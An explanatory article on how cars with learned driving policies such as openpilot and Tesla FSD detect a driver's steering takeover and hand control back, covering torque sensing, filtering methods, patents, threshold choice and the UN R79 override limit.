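# Steering takeover and handback between a human driver and a learned driving policy

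## What are takeover and handback, and which parts of the car carry them out?

Many cars can steer themselves for part of a journey while a person sits at the wheel. In some of them, a neural network trained on driving data, called a learned driving policy, turns sensor input into a path, a curvature or a steering command. The driver and the policy control the same front wheels, so the car needs rules for who steers at each moment. Takeover is the transfer of steering authority from the policy to the driver, whether the driver or the system starts it. Handback is the transfer of that authority back to the policy.

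Suppose a policy is steering a car at 110 km/h on a motorway, about 30 metres per second, and its path runs over a strip of tyre tread in the lane. The driver grips the wheel and pulls left. Engineers call the twisting effort of the hands driver torque and measure it in newton metres. One newton metre is roughly the torque from a half-kilogram weight hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. The takeover happens when driver torque passes the takeover threshold, the level of driver input above which the system treats the driver as steering. This takeover is an override because the driver's input now suppresses the policy's command.

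After the car swings round the tread, the driver brings it back to the middle of the lane and relaxes. Driver torque drops below the release threshold, a lower level at which the system treats the driver as having let go. If takeover and release shared one threshold, a hand pulling at about that strength would switch the steering back and forth between driver and policy. Once torque drops, a timer starts, and if torque stays low for the whole release timeout, the policy automatically starts steering again. This kind of handback is called automatic resumption.

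In a different car, the same pull would have switched the policy off until the driver deliberately engaged it again, a design called latched disengagement. If a driver used to the first car lets go of the wheel in the second, nobody is steering. Researchers call this false belief about which functions are engaged "mode confusion".

### Two learned policies, and who must be ready to steer

The two main examples of learned policies in customers' cars are openpilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The American company comma.ai develops openpilot as open-source software and sells a windscreen device that runs it on more than 350 car models. FSD is closed-source and built into Tesla's cars.

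SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, three of which matter for steering. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to steer at all times, even without a warning. At Level 3, the driver may look away while certain conditions hold, but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without help, so nobody needs to be ready to take over within its operating area.

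TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes FSD as a Level 2 system and Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4. comma.ai's safety document, *Safety*, also places openpilot at Level 2. The level determines who is responsible but indicates little about how much of the driving the software does. For example, an Uber driver in San Francisco estimated using Tesla's system about 95% of the time. Earlier FSD versions required periodic input at the wheel as a sign of attention, but TechSpot reports that Tesla now relies on a cabin camera. A driver can therefore pass the attention check with both hands in their lap, and must reach for the wheel before taking over by steering.

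Both systems changed in 2026. With version 0.11, dated March 17 (kvynlim, *comma.ai openpilot*), comma.ai moved to a policy that learned to drive entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network. On September 21, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 30,000 comma devices, after five crashes that killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Version 0.11.2 followed on October 23.

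Tesla began sending FSD v15 to a first group of customers on November 21, with a wider release planned for December. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the release notes describe an upgrade to every part of an "end-to-end driving network" and a 25-fold improvement in how often a human has to step in at critical moments. Tesla published neither the underlying rate nor the data, so the figure is hard to use. *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026) reports that the first build, 15.0.1, went only to newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada. Elon Musk says the same version runs in Tesla's robotaxis, but *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) notes that customers' cars still need a driver.

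### From the cameras to the road wheels

A steering command passes through several parts before the car turns. Cameras supply images to the learned policy. In openpilot, the policy is a small network that works from the last two seconds of driving, sampled five times a second, according to the release post *openpilot 0.11*. It outputs where the car should go, for instance as a curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend).

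Next comes the steering controller, ordinary control code that turns this target into a command the car's steering can accept. For a speed *v* and a curvature *κ*, the sideways acceleration the car needs is

*a* = *v*²*κ*

so a bend of 1,000 metres' radius at 30 metres per second calls for 0.9 m/s². The controller compares what the car is doing with what the policy specified and corrects the difference. In openpilot this loop runs 100 times a second, according to the outline of the code by kvynlim, in *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*.

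The command then reaches the safety layer, which is simple code or hardware, separate from the neural network, that limits or blocks commands. openpilot's safety layer runs on the panda, a small separate processor between the main computer and the car's internal data network. Commands that get through go to the electric power steering, whose motor turns the steering shaft or pushes the rack, the toothed bar that steers the front wheels.

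The driver's input enters at the end of this chain, after all the software. In nearly every car, a steel shaft connects the steering wheel to the rack, so a pull on the wheel acts directly on the road wheels. A sensor also measures the pull and sends the reading back to the controller and the safety layer, which use it to detect that the driver is steering.

The second route matters because the first can fail. A power steering motor delivers about one horsepower and can put more torque on the shaft than a person can. Manufacturers therefore cap the torque that a driver-assistance command may request, usually according to speed. Within that cap, the driver can overpower the motor. A design that bypassed the cap could leave the driver unable to turn the wheel.

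### The torsion bar

The sensor reading comes from a torsion bar, a short, thin steel rod set into the steering shaft between the steering wheel and the motor. When the driver turns the wheel and the tyres resist, the rod twists slightly. Sensors measure the angle at each end, and the difference gives the torque:

*T* = *k*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)

Here *θ*₁ is the angle at the steering-wheel end, *θ*₂ the angle at the motor end and *k* the stiffness of the rod. If the stiffness were 2 newton metres per degree, a twist of 1.5 degrees would mean a torque of 3 newton metres.

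Carmakers fitted this sensor long before cars steered themselves, because power steering needs it to measure the twist before adding motor torque to help the driver. Takeover detection uses the same signal, but it is an imperfect measure of driver torque because other forces can also twist the bar. When the motor turns a steering wheel that nobody is holding, the wheel's inertia twists the bar, so the car has to filter the signal before treating it as driver torque.

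### Commanding a torque or commanding an angle

Car models differ in the kind of command their steering accepts, and the difference changes what the driver feels during a takeover.

Some cars accept a torque command. If the controller requests 2 newton metres to the right, the motor supplies them. If the driver pulls left with 5, the two torques combine on the same shaft, leaving 3 newton metres to the left, ignoring forces from the road. The wheel feels heavy but still moves. To calculate the torque, openpilot multiplies the sideways acceleration by a factor specific to the car model, adds an allowance for friction and corrects the remaining error by feedback.

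Other cars accept an angle command. The controller requests, for example, 2 degrees to the right, and the car's own steering unit applies whatever torque it takes, up to its limit, to hold the wheel there. If a driver pulls the wheel off target, the motor pushes back, much as it would if a rut in the road had moved the wheel. The wheel yields properly only after some part of the system detects the driver and withdraws or softens the command. Fast detection therefore matters more in an angle-controlled car. In a torque-controlled car, late detection means the driver needs some extra effort, at least as long as the feedback loop does not raise its torque in response.

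The difference between torque and angle control also affects the display in *openpilot 0.11* that shows how close the car is to its steering limit. On torque-controlled cars, the software has both the requested torque and the maximum, but on angle-controlled cars it has only the angle, whose maximum can change with speed, so it estimates the steering effort from the car's sideways acceleration.

### Five states and the events that connect them

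Five states can describe who is steering in any of these designs. In *manual*, the driver steers and the policy is off. In *engaged*, the policy steers. In *overridden*, the driver steers while the policy remains ready to resume. In *latched off*, an override has switched the policy off. In *takeover requested*, the policy usually still steers while the system warns the driver to resume control.

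| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver engages the system and no fault blocks it | Engaged |
| Engaged | Driver input passes the takeover threshold, in a car with automatic resumption | Overridden |
| Overridden | Driver input stays below the release threshold for the full release timeout | Engaged |
| Engaged | Driver input passes the takeover threshold, in a car with latched disengagement | Latched off |
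| Latched off | Driver deliberately engages the system again | Engaged |
| Engaged | System reaches a fault or a limit, or finds the driver inattentive | Takeover requested |
| Takeover requested | Driver takes the wheel | Manual |
| Takeover requested | The cause clears | Engaged |
| Takeover requested | Time runs out with no response | Manual in the plainest designs; others stop the car |
| Any state | Driver presses cancel or, in most designs, the brake | Manual |

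The front wheels behave the same way in manual and latched off, but the car enters the two states differently. A driver who presses cancel knows that the policy is off, whereas a driver whose knee nudged the wheel may not realize this.

The software in openpilot has a similar set of states under other names. Qodo's *Testing State Machine Transitions in openpilot Self-Driving System* reproduces comma.ai's tests for them. The states are disabled, preEnabled (a waiting stage before engagement), enabled, softDisabling and overriding. "Disabled" covers both manual and latched off, and "softDisabling" is a countdown that corresponds to takeover requested. The tests put the software into each state, feed it an event and check the resulting state. If the driver cancels or an event requires immediate shutdown, the software moves from any of the five states to disabled at the next update. The countdown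 also ends in disabled if its cause persists. An override event keeps the software in overriding for as long as it continues, so the motorway driver's pull suspends openpilot's steering but does not end it.

### Steering and speed are separate functions

Steering is lateral control; accelerating and braking are longitudinal control. A driver can engage or override one without the other, and the two may come from different companies. According to openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features*, openpilot replaces the factory lane centring on every supported car, but replaces the factory cruise control only on some. On the rest, comma.ai's software steers while the carmaker's software controls the speed.

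The test code accordingly has one override event for steering and another for speed. An older comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, describes an earlier version in which pressing the accelerator cancelled the whole system by default.

Because of this split, when the driver pulls the wheel to avoid the tyre tread, the cruise control may keep running at 110 km/h. This causes little trouble if the automatic steering resumes by itself. But if the pull latches it off, the cruise control still holds the car's speed, so the driver doesn't feel the gradual slowing that would hint that the car is no longer steering itself.

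### Why the override path sits outside the network

Designers normally keep the override in code separate from the neural network. The most obvious reason is that drivers often take over because the network has made a mistake. A designer could in principle feed driver torque into the network and let it learn when to give way, but then one error could both produce the bad steering and block the driver's correction.

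comma.ai gives the panda this job. As *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes it, a variable named "controls_allowed" determines whether control messages may reach the car at all. Turning on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake clears it. None of this depends on the network or on the main computer, so the company can replace its policy, as it did with version 0.11, and users can experiment with their own, while the code that lets the driver back in stays the same.

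Simple code is also far easier to test. A simple safety check compares a number with a limit, so engineers need to try only values close to the limit, as *openpilot 0.11* notes. No comparable shortcut exists for a network whose input is video. But the simple check is crude, because a threshold on torque alone cannot distinguish a deliberate swerve from an accidental jerk of the wheel.

The current *Safety* document requires that the driver can always retake control immediately "by stepping on the brake pedal or by pressing the cancel button". Steering against openpilot also overrides it, but the requirement covers only the pedal and the button, whose signals are much less ambiguous than the twist that steering produces in a steel rod. A second requirement, that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react, limits how strongly openpilot may steer.

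All of this rests on an assumption stated in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system because an attentive driver is there to act. A safety layer can only block wrong commands, so it cannot supply a command that the driving system fails to send. NHTSA is investigating crashes of this kind, in which cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Lambert quotes the agency's early review as suggesting that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles. No threshold or timer starts a takeover in that situation, so the driver has to see the vehicle ahead and brake or steer.

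## How does the car tell that the driver is steering?

The car detects the driver's steering mainly through the torsion bar's sensor. The sensor gives a single number for the combined effect of the driver's hands, the wheel's inertia and weight, the motor and the road.

Software then has to estimate how much of that number came from the driver. If it detects the driver's input too slowly, the policy keeps steering against someone who is trying to avoid an obstacle. Software that is too sensitive can register a pothole as driver input and stop the policy from steering while nobody is holding the wheel.

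### Why the sensor reading is not driver torque

Newton's second law, applied to the steering wheel alone, gives

*Jα* + *bω* = *D* − *S*

Here *D* is driver torque and *S* is the torque at the sensor. *J* is the wheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation speed), *α* its angular acceleration, *ω* its angular velocity and *b* a damping coefficient for friction that grows with speed. When the wheel is still, the left side is zero and the sensor measures driver torque exactly, but the two torques differ when the wheel moves.

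Suppose nobody is touching the wheel and the motor accelerates it to the left at 30 rad/s². *A Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observer for Steer-by-Wire Systems* (Beving, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.04 kg m² for *J* in its model of a steering wheel. With that value, and ignoring damping, the bar has to supply 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 newton metres to turn the wheel. The sensor would read the same if a driver were holding the wheel back with 1.2 newton metres.

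A wheel that swings 5 degrees to either side three times a second reaches about this acceleration. Ordinary lane keeping is much gentler. When the same swing takes three seconds, the error is less than 0.02 newton metres, so inertia matters mostly when the policy steers abruptly or the road jolts the wheels.

The error can also hide a driver's steering input. If a driver pulls left with 2 newton metres of torque during that leftward jerk, the sensor shows only 0.8, whereas it shows 3.2 if they pull right with the same torque.

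### Comparing the raw reading with a threshold

The simplest method compares each sensor reading directly with the takeover threshold. This adds no delay and is easy to test, but anything that twists the torsion bar hard enough will trigger a takeover.

A patent application, *Takeover determination for a vehicle* (2022), describes how a pothole can make the car wrongly detect driver steering. As the suspension moves, it turns the road wheels slightly, an effect called bump steer, and the resulting torque in the steering column sometimes exceeds the detection threshold. A Toyota application, *False positive request detection* (2025), also describes torque as an unreliable sign of driver intervention and warns that a bump can leave an unprepared driver in control. Patent applicants have a reason to stress the faults of existing methods, so these documents are better evidence of how false alarms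 arise than of how often they occur.

### Requiring the torque to last

A jolt is usually shorter than a deliberate pull, so the software can wait until the torque has stayed high for several samples before treating it as steering. Engineers call this debouncing, after the technique used for electrical switches whose contacts bounce as they close.

openpilot uses it on some cars. Its software reduces the whole question to a true-or-false value named steeringPressed, as if the wheel were a button. *comma-steering-control*, a driving dataset from comma.ai, describes the field as "Is steering wheel pressed by the user?" The answer passes through several steps:

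1. The car's steering unit broadcasts its torque reading on the internal data network.
2. *opendbc*, comma.ai's software library for reading and controlling cars, turns the message into a number.
3. The code drops the sign, so that left and right count alike, and compares the size with a threshold for that make of car.
4. On Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars, the result of the comparison moves a counter up or down.
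5. The counter sets steeringPressed, which in turn raises the steering override event.

In openpilot's 2024 code, the threshold for Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars is 150, or 250 on models that use CAN FD, a newer type of data network. For Toyota it is 100. These figures are in the units of each car's own message, not newton metres, so a threshold of 250 doesn't necessarily mean a harder pull than one of 100.

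The counter updates 100 times a second. It goes up by one when the reading is above the threshold and down by one when it is not, and it stays between 0 and 10. The steeringPressed flag is true while the count is above 5. A driver who starts to pull must keep the reading high for six updates, or about 60 milliseconds, so a single jolt lasting five updates does not set the flag. When the driver lets go after a long pull, the count falls from 10 and the flag clears at the fifth low reading.

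comma.ai added this filtering for Hyundai in version 0.9.1 to reduce erroneous overrides. It tolerates a reading that dips for a moment in the middle of a real pull, which a strict rule of six high readings in a row would not. But the code drops the sign before it counts. A strong vibration that twists the bar left, then right, then left again can fill the counter just as a steady pull does, provided the reading spends more time above the threshold than below it.

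### Filtering the torque or estimating the driver's share

A low-pass filter keeps the sign of the torque. It replaces each reading with a weighted average of recent ones, so a rapid left-right vibration largely cancels out while a steady pull remains. According to Beving and colleagues, drivers steer deliberately at frequencies below 2 Hz, or two full left-right cycles a second, while torque at higher frequencies comes mostly from the passive weight and stiffness of the arms, for instance when the car crosses cobblestones with the driver's hands on the wheel.

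Filtering delays detection. If a driver suddenly applies 3 newton metres of torque and the threshold is 2, the output of a simple filter with a 2 Hz cutoff takes about 87 milliseconds to cross the threshold. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 2.6 metres in that time.

A filter also leaves slow errors in place. To remove those, the car can estimate driver torque by rearranging the wheel equation:

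*D* = *S* + *Jα* + *bω*

The acceleration *α* is hard to measure. If the angle sensor works in steps of 0.1 degrees and the computer reads it 100 times a second, a single step looks like an acceleration of about 17 rad/s², which adds a false 0.7 newton metres to the torque estimate.

Many designs therefore use a disturbance observer, a small mathematical model that runs alongside the real steering and predicts how it should move under the known torques. When the steering moves differently, the observer treats the difference as the effect of an unknown torque, mainly the driver's.

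Carmakers and suppliers have patented several versions. *Vehicle steering device* (Wilhelm, 2019) feeds the torsion-bar torque and the motor's angle into an observer, then smooths the result with a low-pass filter to determine whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. *Driver Torque Estimation Device And Electric Power Steering System* combines the torsion-bar torque with estimates of two disturbances to determine the same thing.

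*Driver torque estimation apparatus and steering system including the same* (2022) adds a correction for gravity. A steering wheel's centre of mass may be off its axis, so the wheel's weight can twist the torsion bar once the wheel has turned. For a 2-kilogram wheel whose centre of mass is 1 centimetre off the axis, this torque reaches about 0.2 newton metres, which is much less than a firm pull but much more than the touch of a resting hand.

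In a simulation by Beving and colleagues, an observer estimated the driver's torque with a delay of only about 14 milliseconds. The simulated car was steer-by-wire, meaning that electronics replace the steel shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The observer used only the angle, speed and torque of the motor attached to the steering wheel, without a torque sensor. It was a Kalman filter, which weighs a model's prediction against each new measurement according to how uncertain each is. A version that modelled friction more realistically had a typical error of 12.0%, against 13.8% for the simpler one.

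They aimed to cancel the unintended part of the driver's torque, not to detect takeovers, and they tested only in simulation. They also note that, with the parameters they chose, the motor measurements determine the driver's torque only weakly. In a real car, the accuracy of an observer's estimate depends on the accuracy of its model. For example, friction in the steering changes with temperature, and an observer that assumes the wrong friction will include the error in its estimate of the driver's torque.

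### Comparing measured torque with expected torque

Apple's *Manual override*, a patent granted in May 2021, takes a more direct route. The controller knows how much torque it has requested from the motor. From a table or formula for that car, it works out the expected torque, which is what the sensor should show if nobody touches the wheel. It then calculates

Δ*τ* = |*τ*expected − *τ*measured|

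and also works out which way the driver is pushing. The motor twists the shaft from one end. A driver who resists it adds to the twist, so the measured torque has the same direction as the expected torque and is larger. A driver who pushes the same way as the motor relieves the twist, so the measured torque shrinks or changes direction.

The patent sorts the results into three torque conditions and adds a separate test based on the angle of the steering wheel.

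| Test | What the sensors show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First torque condition ("super active") | Torque gap above the threshold, driver resisting the motor | Switch to manual at once |
| Second torque condition ("active") | Torque gap above the threshold, driver pushing with the motor | Switch to manual if this lasts, for example, 0.5 or 1 second |
| Third torque condition ("not active") | Torque gap below the threshold | Stay in autonomous mode |
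| Angle condition | Steering wheel away from its commanded angle by more than a threshold | Switch to manual if this lasts, for example, 0.5 seconds |

A driver who pulls against the motor clearly disagrees with how it is steering. A driver who pushes with the motor may want to take over, or may just be following the wheel with a heavy hand, so the controller waits. If the driver pushes gently with the motor in the third condition, the controller can also multiply the motor's torque by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor falls as the torque gap grows, which makes the wheel easier to move.

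The direction rule works well in a bend, where the motor pushes steadily one way. On a straight road, the motor's torque hovers around zero and its direction means little. If the driver pulls hard left to avoid the strip of tyre tread while the motor is applying 0.1 newton metres to the right, the pull resists the motor and the driver takes over at once. If the motor is applying 0.1 newton metres to the left, the same pull counts as following and has to last half a second before the driver takes over. The car covers 15 metres in that time, and in a steer-by-wire car, the patent's main example, no shaft carries the driver's pull to the road wheels in the meantime.

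A designer could fix this by ignoring the direction when the expected torque is near zero. Apple never brought a car to market, so the patent describes how the method would work but not how well it performed on the road.

### Comparing actual angle with commanded angle

The angle condition in Apple's patent detects a driver whose pull is too weak to pass the torque threshold but lasts long enough to move the wheel. It is less useful in an angle-controlled car, where the motor resists the driver and the torque rises well before the angle changes.

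Toyota's patent *False positive request detection* (Liu, Yamamoto and Bao, 2025), granted in August 2025, instead uses an angle comparison to rule out steering by the driver. In the claimed test, the car treats an apparent override as false and keeps the system engaged if the angle of a road wheel is changing faster than one threshold and differs from the commanded angle by more than a second threshold.

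The two patents compare different wheels, so a large gap can indicate a driver steering in Apple's and a pothole in Toyota's. Apple's controller compares the steering wheel's position with where the motor should have put it, and the driver's hand is the most likely reason for a difference. Toyota's compares a road wheel's position with the command that controls it. When the driver turns the steering wheel, the command changes and the road wheel follows it closely, so the gap stays small. A pothole can knock the road wheel aside without changing the command, which creates a large gap.

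With Toyota's test, the car could discard a real override. For example, a driver who hits a pothole while swerving might meet both of the test's conditions.

### Sensing hands and eyes

Some cars have a capacitive sensor in the steering wheel rim, which detects the change in an electric field when skin comes close. Unlike a torsion bar, it can detect a hand that applies no torque.

Carmakers' manuals describe cases where the car may misjudge whether the driver is holding or steering the wheel. Hyundai's *Lane Following Assist operation* warns that the car may tell drivers to put their hands on the wheel when they are already holding it very lightly, and that objects attached to the wheel may keep the warning from working properly. Toyota's *Emergency Driving Stop System*, which stops the car if the driver becomes unresponsive, uses steering wheel operation to assess the driver's condition.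 An unconscious driver's weight can register as steering, and the manual warns that the system may not work if the driver is leaning on the wheel.

A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of a takeover. Drivers of many Level 2 systems are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel the whole time, so a sensor in the rim gives the same reading whether they are supervising or steering. Similarly, a camera pointed at the driver's face shows where they are looking, but not what they want the car to do.

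These sensors are more useful for checking a torque reading. In *Takeover determination for a vehicle*, torque above the normal threshold counts as a takeover only if the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes face forward. If a camera or map shows a pothole or other disturbance in the road, and an accelerometer registers a jolt, the computer uses a higher threshold instead. The application also describes a neural network that would weigh all these signals, trained on test drives over known bumps with deliberate takeovers. That would add a learned component to the override path, which designers usually keep simple.

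The extra checks reject false alarms, but they also reject some real steering. Someone who looks over their shoulder and steers into the next lane fails the check that the driver's eyes face forward. Drivers also tend to swerve where the road is damaged, and this design makes them pull harder there.

Conversely, steering doesn't reliably show that the driver is paying attention. openpilot used to restart its driver-distraction timer whenever the driver overrode the steering, so an accidental nudge could make an inattentive driver look attentive. Since version 0.9.1, an override no longer restarts the timer while the camera can see the driver's face.

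### One torque trace under three methods

The following made-up trace shows the delay and false alarms that the methods produce. The car samples the torque every 20 milliseconds, and the takeover threshold is 2 newton metres in either direction. A pothole jolts the steering at 20 milliseconds, and the driver begins to pull at 100 milliseconds.

The raw method tests each reading by itself. The debounced method requires three high readings in a row, ignoring their sign. The filtered method moves its value a quarter of the way towards each new reading and compares that value with the threshold.

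| Time (ms) | Reading (N m) | Raw | Debounced | Filtered value (N m) | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | No | No | 0.20 | No |
| 20 | 2.8 | **Yes (false)** | No | 0.85 | No |
| 40 | −2.4 | **Yes (false)** | No | 0.04 | No |
| 60 | 1.1 | No | No | 0.30 | No |
| 80 | 0.3 | No | No | 0.30 | No |
| 100 | 0.9 | No | No | 0.45 | No |
| 120 | 2.3 | **Yes** | No | 0.91 | No |
| 140 | 2.9 | **Yes** | No | 1.41 | No |
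| 160 | 3.2 | **Yes** | **Yes** | 1.86 | No |
| 180 | 3.2 | **Yes** | **Yes** | 2.19 | **Yes** |

The raw method detects the driver first, at 120 milliseconds, but it has already raised a false alarm at the pothole. In a car with latched disengagement, that alarm would have switched the policy off 100 milliseconds before the driver took over. Debouncing avoids the false alarm but detects the driver 40 milliseconds later than the raw method, and the car travels 1.2 metres along the motorway in that time. Filtering detects the driver 60 milliseconds later than the raw method, in which time the car travels 1.8 metres.

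The two slower methods would give different results if the jolt were slightly longer. If the reading at 60 milliseconds had been 2.2 instead of 1.1, the debounced method would have counted three high readings and raised a false alarm. The filtered value would have reached only 0.58, because the leftward and rightward readings mostly cancel.

The order in which the methods detect steering also depends on how hard the driver pulls. Starting from rest, a sudden pull of 6 newton metres takes the filtered value past the threshold at the second reading, one reading sooner than debouncing. A steady pull of 2.1 newton metres takes 11 readings, so a driver who steers barely hard enough waits 200 milliseconds longer than with the raw method.

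## How is the takeover threshold chosen?

An engineer has to choose how much driver torque counts as a takeover, however well the car estimates that torque. If the threshold is too low, a pothole or a resting hand can stop the policy from steering when nobody has decided to take over. If it is too high, a driver swerving round an obstacle has to steer against the motor's resistance. Better filtering reduces both errors, but with any given filter, moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common.

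A high threshold also annoys drivers. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, a study that used steering robots and sensors on test cars, lists high override torque among the likely signs of a poor user experience. Drivers who dislike how a system feels may switch it off.

### How hard drivers pull

The threshold must be lower than the torque drivers apply when they urgently need to steer. *Study on the Driver/Steering Wheel Interaction in Emergency Situations* (Comolli, Gobbi and Mastinu, 2020) measured this torque in eight men aged 24 to 57. Each man drove over a kick plate, a section of track that slides sideways under the rear wheels and starts a spin. He did this six times with both hands on the wheel and three times with one, while sensors in the wheel recorded the force from each hand.

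When the drivers turned the correct way at once, their torque averaged 4.4 newton metres with two hands and 3.8 with one. When they first turned the wrong way, it averaged 5.9 and 4.8. The men pulled only as hard as the situation seemed to need, so these figures are below their full strength.

The sensors also picked up a reflex in the drivers' arms about 0.14 seconds after the plate moved, before the steering wheel had turned. The reflex torque was about 20% as large as the deliberate torque that followed, or roughly 0.9 newton metres with two hands. A takeover threshold below this could therefore hand the steering to a driver who has not yet decided which way to turn.

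The kick-plate test included only eight men, so it provides little information about weaker drivers. *Braking and Steering Effort Capabilities of Drivers* describes an experiment in which women were changing lanes when the steering suddenly became much heavier. The experiment measured power, which is torque multiplied by the speed at which the wheel turns, and 95% of the women could produce at least 0.023 horsepower, or about 17 watts. The men in the kick-plate test reached about 41 watts with two hands, without necessarily trying their hardest.

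One-handed steering also matters when choosing the threshold, because it is common. *Driver–Steering Wheel Interaction during Cornering* tested ten non-professional drivers in a simulator and found that some produced most of the torque with one arm while others used both. Some disabled drivers need even lighter controls. *On the Assessment of Fitness to Drive*, by Dols, Girbes-Juan and Jimenez, discusses a European directive meant to let specialists adapt the force on a car's main controls to the driver. If a workshop lightens the steering but leaves the takeover threshold unchanged, the driver could be able to steer the car but not easily override the policy.

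### Weighing the two errors

An engineer can write the choice as an expected cost:

*C*(*T*) = *F*(*T*) × *h*F + *M*(*T*) × *h*M

*T* is the threshold, *F* is the number of false takeovers over a given amount of driving, and *M* is the number of missed takeovers, meaning real pulls that stay below the threshold. A false takeover causes an average harm of *h*F, and a missed takeover causes an average harm of *h*M. As *T* rises, *F* falls and *M* grows. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total harm from both.

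Suppose that 1,000 hours of driving include 1,000 jolts and 10 emergency pulls by the driver. The peak torques of the jolts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 newton metres, so strong jolts are much rarer than weak ones. The peak torques of the pulls follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4.4 newton metres and a standard deviation of 1.1, close to the two-handed results from the kick plate. Each missed takeover does 20 units of harm. The last two columns give the total harm if each false takeover does 1 unit or 10 units, respectively. Everything here except the strength of the pulls is invented.

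| Threshold (N m) | False takeovers | Missed takeovers | Cost if *h*F = 1 | Cost if *h*F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 0.01 | 136 | 1,354 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.15 | 21 | 186 |
| 2.5 | 6.7 | 0.42 | **15** | 76 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 23 | **45** |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 | 75 |

If a false takeover does the milder harm, the best of the five thresholds is 2.5 newton metres. A false takeover might be ten times as harmful if the car latches disengagement and the driver is looking away, and the best threshold is then 3 newton metres. The right threshold therefore depends on what the car does after a takeover as well as on how it detects one.

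The harm of a missed takeover varies too. It is usually greater in an angle-controlled car, which argues for a lower threshold there.

An average can also hide that a threshold misses some drivers' pulls far more often than others'. A threshold of 3 newton metres misses only a tenth of the pulls in the example, but it would miss half the emergency pulls of a driver whose pulls average 3. A designer may reasonably cap the threshold at a torque that nearly every driver can reach, and minimize the expected cost only below that cap.

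### The 50-newton limit

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which governs steering equipment in the countries that apply it, requires that the force a driver needs to override the steering not exceed 50 newtons.

The limit applies to functions that help the driver keep the car in its lane and to those that carry out a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change, at the driver's command. It also applies to corrective steering, which acts only briefly, for example to steady the car in a side wind or stop it leaving its lane. The 2018 text does not cover functions that keep the car in its lane for long periods without further confirmation from the driver, or functions that propose or decide on lane changes themselves. Emergency steering has a separate override clause.

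Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel. For a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, the limit works out at

50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N m

On a smaller wheel, with a radius of 0.17 metres, the same force gives 8.5 newton metres. Both values assume that the hand pulls along the rim. A driver who pulls partly towards their chest needs more force for the same torque.

The limit of 9.5 newton metres is more than twice the average two-handed torque in the kick-plate test. A driver who can deliver only 17 watts could turn the wheel against that torque at about 100 degrees per second (17 W / 9.5 N m = 1.8 rad/s), if the driver can deliver the same power at that speed. The men in the kick-plate test turned the wheel at about 510 degrees per second. A car could therefore meet the limit and still leave a weaker driver too slow to avoid an obstacle.

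An earlier draft of the rules required designers to suppress "excessive intervention", for example through too much steering torque, but gave no number for "excessive". OICA, the international association of carmakers, called for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). Carmakers need a measurable limit to design and test against.

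OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, later tested a 50-newton override force on a bench. All the participants agreed they could handle it easily, and the two associations concluded that it suited every category of automatic steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*, an index of the regulatory papers, dates the bench study to August 2017. Korea had submitted a paper on override effort that June, and OICA submitted another on the maximum force in November.

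The bench test is weak evidence about emergencies. People in a bench test know the force is coming and have nothing to avoid, and the organizations that ran the test had an interest in a generous limit. The experiment with women drivers comes closer to a real emergency because the extra effort surprised them in the middle of a manoeuvre.

The 50 newtons are also an upper limit on the driver's effort, not a recommended takeover threshold. The clause sets no minimum, so a car whose steering the driver could override with the lightest touch would comply.

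### Published values and their units

Carmakers seldom publish their takeover thresholds. The available numbers describe different things, and some of them have no physical unit.

| Published value | What it limits or triggers | In newton metres |
|---|---|---|
| 50 newtons | Most effort the UN rules allow for an override | 9.5 at a radius of 0.19 m |
| 3 newton metres | Example of a cap on the torque a lane-centring system may request | 3 |
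| 100 raw units | openpilot's takeover threshold for Toyota and Lexus | Needs a scale factor |
| 150 raw units | openpilot's threshold for Hyundai, Kia and Genesis | Needs a scale factor |
| 250 raw units | The same, on models with the newer CAN FD network | Needs a scale factor |

The cap of 3 newton metres comes from *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US regulator NHTSA. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, a driver can cancel that torque with about 16 newtons at the rim. A low cap makes a high takeover threshold less dangerous, because the driver can overpower the motor even if the software never detects a takeover. But Becker and colleagues note that it also limits the bends the system can handle.

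openpilot's Toyota threshold shows how easily raw units mislead. The file that sets it at 100 also gives 1,500 as the largest steering command. It would be wrong to conclude that a driver takes over with a fifteenth of the motor's maximum torque, because the sensor reading and the command use separate scales. Even within the brand, the code scales the motor's torque reading by 73 on most models, 66 on the Prius and 88 on the Corolla.

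Contributors to openpilot's car library have tried to fix this for some makes. One of its *Pull requests* (proposed code changes), from July 2023, adds a conversion to newton metres for Subaru's driver torque sensor.

Anyone with access to the car's data can estimate the missing factor by hanging a 1-kilogram weight from the side of the steering wheel's rim. At 0.19 metres from the centre, the weight applies about 1.9 newton metres. If the wheel stays still, the change in the sensor's raw reading corresponds to that torque. Testing several weights on each side would show whether the scale is linear and whether a reading of zero means zero torque.

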